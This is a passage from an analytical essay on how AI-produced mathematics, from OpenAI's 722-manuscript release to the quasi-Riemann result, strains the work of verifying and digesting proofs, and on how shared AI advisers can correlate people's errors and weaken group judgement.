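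Most of these automated accounts follow fixed rules to do routine jobs, and AI agents submitted only 1.7% of all the pull requests in the study. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when AI agents write most of the code. Xu and colleagues also didn't assign Copilot to maintainers at random. Some projects may have turned it on because they expected more contributions, in which case Copilot didn't cause the whole increase. A second analysis, based on how heavily each maintainer used Copilot, doesn't resolve this, because the standard error for human pull requests is larger than the estimated effect.

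Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review adds to maintainers' burden, but they counted pull requests and comments, not hours. If a maintainer has 10% more pull requests to review, total review time still falls if Copilot saves more than about 9% of the time spent on each. That seems possible for small changes, where Copilot's speed advantage was greatest, and less likely for large ones.

King imagines a journal review process that takes a week and a half. Long waits for a decision now give authors a reason to be careful about what they submit and where. With fast AI reviews, they could submit a rough draft, collect useful comments, and try another journal two weeks later. An editor would have to make a decision on each submission.

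## From a correct result to one that people understand

Human or AI referees can establish that a result is correct without making it useful to anyone. Other researchers can build on the ideas in a proof only after somebody has digested it, and mathematics now has hundreds of results that nobody has yet digested.

### Thurston on what proofs are for

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields Medal winner William Thurston rejected the idea that mathematicians have an "abstract production quota" of theorems and proofs to fill. In his view, they succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Tao quotes this passage and considers it no less relevant now.

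One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Mathematicians wanted to know why four colours are enough, and they couldn't learn that from a long list of cases.

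Thurston also described his own experience with foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. In the early 1970s he quickly proved a series of major theorems about them. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was solving all the problems that remained. He believed that plenty of good problems were left, but his dense papers had given readers little chance to learn how he thought. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching the background and how he thought about the subject, and many of the people he taught went on to prove theorems of their own.

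This is one man's recollection, and some people may have left foliations because the best problems were gone. Still, it is a precedent for a very productive author driving people out of a field with correct proofs. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science describes something similar in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He says that OpenAI's model has "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had little time to adapt.

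### Tao's five stages

Tao divides the path from an open problem to shared knowledge into five stages:

1. **Generation.** Someone, or some system, produces a proof.
2. **Verification.** A person or a proof checker confirms that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Digestion and acceptance.** Other mathematicians absorb the result, come to value it, and use it in their own work.
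5. **Canonicalisation.** The field restates the result in its natural generality, finds "its right proof rather than its first proof", and puts it in the textbooks.

AI has sped up the first two stages most, because solving a problem and checking a proof have clear targets. The third stage, good exposition, has a vaguer target. Authors and their tools can't complete the fourth stage, acceptance, because it depends on what other people do with the result. The fifth stage needs broad agreement across a field and is the slowest.

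Tao therefore expects proofs to be produced faster than anyone can verify them, and verified faster than anyone can write them up readably. He expects even the correct, readable proofs to overwhelm volunteer referees, and the published ones to be too numerous to work into a definitive theory. He calls this "proof indigestion". It had already begun on a small scale by August 2026, when the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Several of the people who submitted them had said they weren't qualified to vouch for them either.

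This matters more now because the stages used to advance together. Anyone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied elsewhere, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of overall progress. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI companies have commercial reasons to target famous open problems, and their systems can solve them without the learning, teaching and wider application that used to follow.

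Tao also warns that exposition can be too smooth. When people write proofs, they tend to leave signs of the hard parts, perhaps an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written proofs often spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the new ideas, and polishing the prose can make the two even harder to tell apart. As a student, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, and he credits that struggle with teaching him how Bourgain thought. His experience suggests that visible difficulty can help readers, but it is weaker evidence that it usually does, since some readers presumably gave up.

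### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, shows the gap between checking a result and understanding it, even when the check doesn't require Lean. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The conjecture was that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere at once. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can confirm by hand that the map can be undone near every point and yet sends two different points to the same place.

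The counterexample had then been generated and verified, but nobody could easily see where the map had come from. Without knowing that, a mathematician can't tell whether it is an isolated curiosity or one of a large family, or how the conjecture should be corrected. Tao wrote a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog to explore its origin. He discussed the problem with a chatbot, which also checked some of the calculations, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

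Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, takes this as a sign that people are becoming messengers. He compares them to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get either one win and one loss or two draws, without understanding either game. The comparison would fit someone who pasted a chatbot's explanation into a blog, but it fits less well if the person questions the explanation, finds gaps in it and can afterwards explain the result unaided.

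### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company grouped them into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which is publicly available. The Navier–Stokes solution a month earlier had needed far more reasoning.

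The release got much less far along Tao's later stages than along the first:

| Stage | What existed |
|---|---|
| Generation | 722 manuscripts in 372 families |
| Verification | Formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems at release, and for about 42% of the main results by late November |
| Exposition | A guide of about 40 pages, and summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 families |
| Digestion | A promise to fund workshops and conferences |
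| Canonicalisation | Nothing so far |

The figure of 127 comes from Hindustan Times (2026), and the later one from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The increase fits OpenAI's promise to keep adding formal proofs.

The 372 results took a little over 1,100 hours of computing, at three hours each. If an expert needed just one 40-hour week to understand each family, all of them would take almost 15,000 hours. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, so a week is probably too short. In principle 372 experts could do it in a week, but only a few people have the background for any given paper, and they have other work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga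 a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and spelling out assumptions, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had carefully read most of the others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable,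 but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Specialists complained more about the writing than about mistakes. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

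That was an improvement on a nearly 250-page release in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in it used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. As with the Yang–Mills proof, missing credit makes it harder for readers to find the papers that explain the ideas.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The list would help people understand the results as well as judge the model. If the model solved one problem but failed on a closely related one, a mathematician could look for the feature that made the difference.

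### How mathematicians digested the quasi-Riemann result

The most famous result in the release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It keeps the real parts of the zeta function's zeros a fixed distance below 1, rather than placing them at exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that no real part can reach 1, but the margin they could prove shrank towards zero for zeros higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, at any height. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

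The paper was 49 pages long, and people had edited it for readability. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the result horribly written and thought any mathematics journal would reject them immediately. A few weeks later, he said he had summarised the argument in half a page.

Half a page isn't enough to prove the theorem, since a reader would still need most of the technical estimates. What it can hold is the plan. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)*, outlines a related proof whose plan is fairly simple:

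1. Take a long weighted sum and calculate its size in two ways.
2. The first calculation gives a ceiling on how fast the sum can grow as it takes in more terms.
3. The second isolates a main term that depends on 1 divided by the zeta function.
4. Where the zeta function is zero, that reciprocal becomes infinite. A zero with too large a real part would make the main term grow faster than the ceiling allows, so no such zero exists.

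Someone who knows this can see the purpose of each estimate in the technical pages, which is either to lower the ceiling or to isolate the main term. They can also ask which parts of the original proof were necessary. OpenAI's papers used special features of one number system, built from the square root of −3. Ji's proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, so those features weren't essential. It also saves space by treating a single function instead of a large family, and by citing a published theorem where OpenAI's proof derived what it needed from scratch. The resulting limit, 599/600, is much weaker, but any fixed limit below 1 is enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

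Other people sought stronger results. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), both from October, lower the limit below 7/8 by adjusting the parameters of OpenAI's argument, and end with the same kind of contradiction. Experts also worked out how much of the argument was new. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the argument relies on many things that people had "toyed with" but never put together.

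People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the limit of 7/8 as given and states that neither OpenAI's proof nor its formal version was examined. The constant is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The best proven upper bound was 0.2, and OpenAI's theorem, if correct, lowers it to about 0.14. Mathematicians rely on one another's theorems like this all the time, which is a fair objection to the claim that a correct result is useless until people understand it.

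But the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November made the bound of 0.14 obsolete, along with every limit on the zeros of the zeta function between 1/2 and 1. Mathematicians could still try OpenAI's argument on other functions, but only if they had learned how it works and not just used the number 7/8.

The people who digested the result also had AI help. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the first version of Ji's paper, and it helped to draft *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* and to search for its better bounds. Quasi-Riemann was also the most famous of the 372 families, so it attracted far more experts than a typical one will. This case shows how quickly people can digest a result under the best conditions.

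### The medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 8,000 people have since signed it. The medallists argue that AI companies use open problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians use them as landmarks that show how well they understand a subject. They fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy fertile ground instead of giving rise to new ideas.

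Their explanation is that a solution becomes a tool for others only after a community spends years giving talks about it, simplifying it and connecting it to older work. Companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or credit the old ones, and then depend on mathematicians to do the rest. Supervisors also choose many problems because a student will learn from working on them, and that purpose is lost when a company's model solves them first.

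The medallists write in their letter that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. They don't call for mathematicians to stop using it. Their claim about fertile ground is a prediction, and the evidence from the first two months is mixed. The quasi-Riemann proof led to several new papers within weeks, but Pingali describes young researchers losing their programmes. Tao had become more worried by 9 October, when he said in a lecture at Caltech that blindly optimising for problem-solving alone was "now actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics.

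In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the letter that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. It may likewise take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

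The comparison with the classification of finite simple groups is a good answer to anyone who demands that one person understand the whole of a proof. It is a weaker guide to how fast a community can absorb AI-produced work, because the people who classified the groups understood their own parts as they wrote them. With an AI-produced proof, the community has to start from nothing, and on one day in October it received 372 families of results.

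### The case for rejecting AI mathematics

Weinreich goes much further than the medallists and argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him after he circulated his essay, and their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September. After the October release, the association asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and described the simultaneous publication of over 700 files as a demonstration of power.

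He mainly argues that papers matter because of what writing them does to the author. In his view, a paper certifies that a mathematician has worked through something and understood it completely, so a paper written by an AI system certifies nothing, even if every line is correct. He therefore rejects Tao's suggestion that prestige should shift from people who find proofs to people who verify and digest them. He argues that reading can't replace writing because people understand their own work better than anything they have refereed. He also thinks that checking large numbers of AI-generated papers would be boring, and that companies would soon offer to automate that too.

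Weinreich is probably right that writing a proof teaches more than reading one, but it doesn't follow that reading teaches too little. Every mathematician uses hundreds of theorems that other people proved, and learned most of them from lectures and textbooks. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) agrees with Weinreich that understanding is the real product of mathematics and calls theorems its "residue". On that view, a proof from any source could be worth having, as long as people work to understand it.

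Weinreich proposes that journals, instead of naming authors, recognise as a "co-owner" anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as readers now expect its author to, even years after publication. Some papers might have a few co-owners and others hundreds. This would reward people directly for understanding papers, and it would work equally well for papers produced by AI. However, explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take a whole graduate course. Weinreich replies that mathematicians who no longer write papers will have the time.

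### Can AI do the explaining?

If AI systems can find proofs, they may soon explain them as well, which could help people understand new results faster. Some mathematicians already use them for this. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and overall picture in an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself, rather than reading the paper directly. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, found one of ChatGPT's arguments wordy and had it rewrite the argument as a conventional paper.

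The best test so far comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. Tao describes its second batch, in which experts refereed four AI systems' answers for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an answer that was nearly flawless or needed only minor revisions. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for the project, partly through research grants to the referees. Ten problems is also a small sample, and an explanation that satisfies a referee may not be clear to someone who knows the field less well. But the result shows that AI-produced proofs don't have to be as poorly written as those in OpenAI's papers. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results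 on major math problems*.

Harder proofs are less encouraging. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read a paper that Claude had written and gave up after two hours, saying there was something in it but it was too complicated. Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with AI help. Its second version appeared two days after the announcement and ran to 265 pages, but a central step still rested on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove. The guide came out remarkably fast for a proof of 17 million lines, but it leaves plenty for people to do.

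The model that explains a proof may also be weaker than the one that found it. When Melissa Lee of Monash University asked a public version of ChatGPT about OpenAI's October results, it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". Either that paper had a serious flaw or the public model couldn't follow it, and a reader who needed the explanation couldn't tell which.

### Feeling convinced

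A clear explanation can make readers feel that they understand something when they don't. AI systems are very good at convincing people. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

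Those experiments measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, so they don't show that AI explanations of mathematics mislead anyone. But they do show that a reader's confidence after talking to an AI system is poor evidence of what the reader has learned, because the system can raise confidence by being persuasive. Lean can stop a mathematician from believing a false theorem, but the mathematician can still believe a wrong explanation of why a true theorem holds.

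Teachers test understanding by asking students to use what they have learned. A mathematician who understands the quasi-Riemann argument should be able to say what would go wrong if the ceiling on the sum were slightly higher, or adapt the proof to another number system. Kerr's habit of filling in the details himself is a similar test, since he will notice if he can't. The accounts of mathematicians using AI explanations are still anecdotes, so they can't show how often readers would pass such tests, or whether those readers would do better with a person's explanation.

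The risk is greater outside mathematics. Someone who asks an AI system to explain an economic forecast may have to wait years to find out whether the explanation was right.

### When a whole field grows

Besides creating a backlog of individual results, too many papers can change which ideas a field takes up. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already well known.

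When electrical and electronic engineering, for example, published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share for the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In large fields the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper had a smaller chance of ever joining it.

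Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Readers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, and they more easily recognise new work that relates to them. A paper with an unfamiliar idea needs time to find readers who will discuss it and build on it, but in a crowded field more papers arrive before that can happen. More output can therefore make it harder for any new idea to become established.

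Citations are an imperfect measure of this. A field may keep citing the same papers because they are right, and authors often cite a famous paper out of habit while getting their ideas from a newer one. Large fields may also differ from small ones in other ways, although Chu and Evans saw the pattern within fields as they grew. Their data come from before AI wrote papers or searched the literature on people's behalf. An AI system that reads every new paper could bring neglected ones to the right readers. It could also worsen the concentration if it recommends the most-cited papers.

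*Could AI Slow Science?*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this to AI. It describes a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of scientific papers has been doubling roughly every 12 years, while several attempts to measure progress find that it has stayed flat or slowed. If progress is limited by the time a community needs to absorb ideas, tools that help scientists write more papers would not speed it up and could even slow it down, much as adding lanes to a motorway doesn't help when the delay is at a tollbooth.

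One objection is that nobody has a good measure of scientific progress, so the slowdown may partly reflect the choice of measure. Another is that progress may have slowed because the remaining problems are harder or take longer to train for, as Benjamin Jones argued about inventors. In that case, AI systems that solve hard problems would help directly.

The October release makes the disagreement more concrete. thezvi (2026) reports that it included 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. It also lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25, which means the work grows more slowly as the matrices get larger. These results are hard to call output without progress, but the new multiplication method isn't faster in practice at any size that people have found, so for now its value lies in the ideas that led to it. To turn those ideas into a faster program,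 a person or another AI system would first have to work out which parts of the method cause the impractical overhead and which produce the gain.

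## Combining many people's judgements when they consult the same models

A proof checker can't settle most claims, so communities rely on the combined judgement of many people. Combined judgement can be far more reliable than the individual judgements, but only if people make different mistakes. If everyone consults the same AI model, they may share its mistakes, so the group's judgement can get worse even as each person's improves.

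### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out the conditions of his theorem:

- Everyone votes for one of two options, exactly one of which is correct, and the majority wins.
- All voters have the same chance of being right, and it is better than 50%.
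- The voters are independent, so the fact that one of them is wrong reveals nothing about the others.

An odd-numbered group that meets these conditions becomes more reliable as it grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer do, which happens about 2% of the time. If each person instead has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

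Now suppose everyone copies the answer of one AI model that is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the accuracy of the group's majority vote falls from 98% to 90%, because 101 copies of an answer contain no more information than one. The group therefore makes five times as many mistakes. Nobody has a personal reason to stop copying, since each person is right far more often with the model.

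### A minority of copiers is enough

In practice, people will follow the AI model only some of the time. Karge describes a standard way to represent this, in which each voter copies an outside "opinion leader" with a certain probability and otherwise votes independently. The table shows the results for the same 101 people, with the AI model as the opinion leader.

| Chance that a person copies the model | Each person is right | The majority is right |
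|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 20% | 66% | 93% |
| 30% | 69% | 91% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

When people copy the model 30% of the time, their individual accuracy has risen by only 9 of the 30 percentage points available, but the group's accuracy has already fallen nearly as far as copying can lower it. When the model is wrong, only people who didn't copy it can vote correctly. If people copy with probability π, the share of correct votes in those cases is (1 − π) × 60%. This falls below half once π exceeds one in six, so a large group is then wrong almost every time the model is.

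The group would do better to count the model as an extra voter. If the group knows how accurate everyone is, the best weight for each independent voter is proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right. This rule gives the model about 5.4 times the weight of one person. Adding its answer with that weight to 101 independent votes raises the group's accuracy to about 99%.

### How many independent judges a group is worth

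Real people are never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and took the same courses. Statisticians describe this with the correlation *r* between two judges' votes, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of judges in a group of *n* is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives how many independent judges are equivalent to *n* correlated ones. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the sum of *n* votes is *n* of these terms plus *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of judges, where *r* is the correlation between two judges' votes. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average vote, *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average vote of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)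 independent judges would have the same variance.

If the correlation between people's errors is *r* = 0.1, 101 people count as about 9 independent people. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 10.

This makes the case against copying much less clear. Nine independent people who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority only about 73% of the time. They would do much better by following a model that is right 90% of the time. The harm a shared model does therefore depends on how independent people were before they had it.

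The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for votes. Karge shows that when voters copy an opinion leader who is exactly as accurate as they are, the correlation between them is π², where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that people copy about 32% of the time. If the voters and the leader are each right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 people is then right about 61% of the time instead of 73%. Mistakes that spread from one source do more damage than an equal correlation from many small overlaps.

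### Different models, similar mistakes

Consulting several models instead of one may add few independent judgements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that when nine AI judges from seven model families classified the same items, their votes were worth only about two independent votes, and the panel did no better than its best member.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of 21 AI judges that checked product data for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Switching to another company's model therefore reduced the correlation, but most of it remained. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining judges can help even when their errors are correlated.

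*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option would also attract many people.

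*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) uses the Q-statistic to compare the overlap in errors among people with that among language models. The statistic is 0 when two judges err independently and approaches 1 when they err on the same items. It averaged 0.39 between people and 0.86 between language models.

A very different task produced a similar-looking result that is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are old, and the measure exaggerates how much they have in common. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, so all forecasters' errors on an event include the same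 outcome. If two people guessed independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the human range comes from the same calculation.

Discussing a question can still make a group of different models more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), small groups of language models deliberated about tasks that included reviewing machine-learning papers and forecasting sports results. When groups mixed models from three families, deliberating led to smaller errors than averaging the models' separate answers. Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from deliberating.

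### What to make of advisers who disagree

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. Someone who consults several models and treats every split as a warning would therefore often distrust an excellent panel.

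The size of the majority matters. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's accuracy improved after four of five AI advisers agreed, but not significantly when the advisers split almost evenly.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence that they are right when the models are alike. Three independent models that are each right 90% of the time would all be wrong on one question in a thousand. If they are instead versions of one model and always agree, they would all be wrong on one question in ten. The user can't tell these cases apart from three matching answers alone.

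### Novices who shared an AI adviser

In the arithmetic so far, people either copy the model or ignore it. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on what people do with a shared adviser when they can examine its reasoning. The participants were 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first experiment, 336 novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, with AI help during training, diagnosis, both or neither. The AI gave a probability of cancer, highlighted the suspicious nodule and listed the nodule's features.

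He and colleagues then combined the diagnoses of every possible group of three by majority vote. They compared the results with what three independent people of the same accuracy would have achieved:

| AI help | Average novice | Majority of three | Three independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
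| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Sharing an AI during diagnosis made the groups behave more like independent people. One reason is that the same difficult scans misled many of the unaided novices, so their judgements were far from independent. Novices who had the AI only during diagnosis also didn't simply copy it. They disagreed with it in 67% of the cases where it was wrong and in 23% of those where it was right.

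AI help given only during training was slightly worse for groups. It made individuals more accurate, but the gap between real and independent groups grew from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points, perhaps because everyone learned to look for the same features. The groups of three existed only in the analysis, and groups that small can't show the damage that a shared mistake does to a much larger crowd. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that access to the same model doesn't necessarily make people's errors more alike.

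Spiro looked for a shared influence from AI models in a large crowd of real forecasters, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, but no further than one would expect if both were moving towards the truth. This is only weak evidence that people kept their independence, because the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used the first forecasts recorded from February 2023, when few people can have been relying on ChatGPT.

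### Narrower research topics

A research community also pools judgements about which questions deserve attention. If scientists choose topics that suit the same tools, together they may neglect other topics, even when each chooses sensibly. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them as research that used AI.

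Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure how wide a range of subjects the papers covered, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to the farthest paper in it. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

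Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many people working around a popular result without forming a connected field. They attribute the narrowing to AI working best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards established problems and away from questions with little data.

The distance depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, but AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, how evenly papers spread across topics. A bigger problem is that both measures compare AI papers with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole may have covered as wide a range of topics as before. It would narrow only if AI drew people or money away from other topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of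 their AI papers used older methods such as image classifiers, not chatbots.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ChatGPT made stories individually more creative but collectively less varied, and AI-assisted brainstorming produced more similar ideas. The AI peer reviewers that kept making the same points are another example of this lack of variety.

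### Judging first and consulting later

If a group's value depends on its members' independence, people could record their own judgements before seeing anyone else's. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) provides some support for this, using data from 1,894 human forecasters in 281 teams. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Forecasters randomly assigned the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those assigned different training.

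This suggests that sharing answers reduces independence more than sharing methods does, the reverse of what He and colleagues found in the hospital. The best time to consult an AI may depend on how much people already know, because skilled forecasters have independent views to lose, while novices mostly share the same misconceptions.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter procedure. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

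Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared what it would have decided with decisions made under the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice. The separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

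The improvement came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice in such cases accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person working alone agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake and rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of those disputes. People who had seen the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

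The procedure needed a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is hard to provide when reviewers are already scarce. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for these disagreements, as Berger and colleagues suggest, but a journal with too few specialists would still need them for every one.

The procedure also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. If two people are each right 60% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, all independently, the procedure gives the correct answer only 79% of the time, because the two people often outvote the AI when it is right. If the people are each right 80% of the time, the result rises to 93%, which beats the AI alone. In the real data, the procedure lost to AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on a task where people did barely better than chance. As models improve, the procedure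 will lose on more tasks unless the vote gives the AI extra weight.

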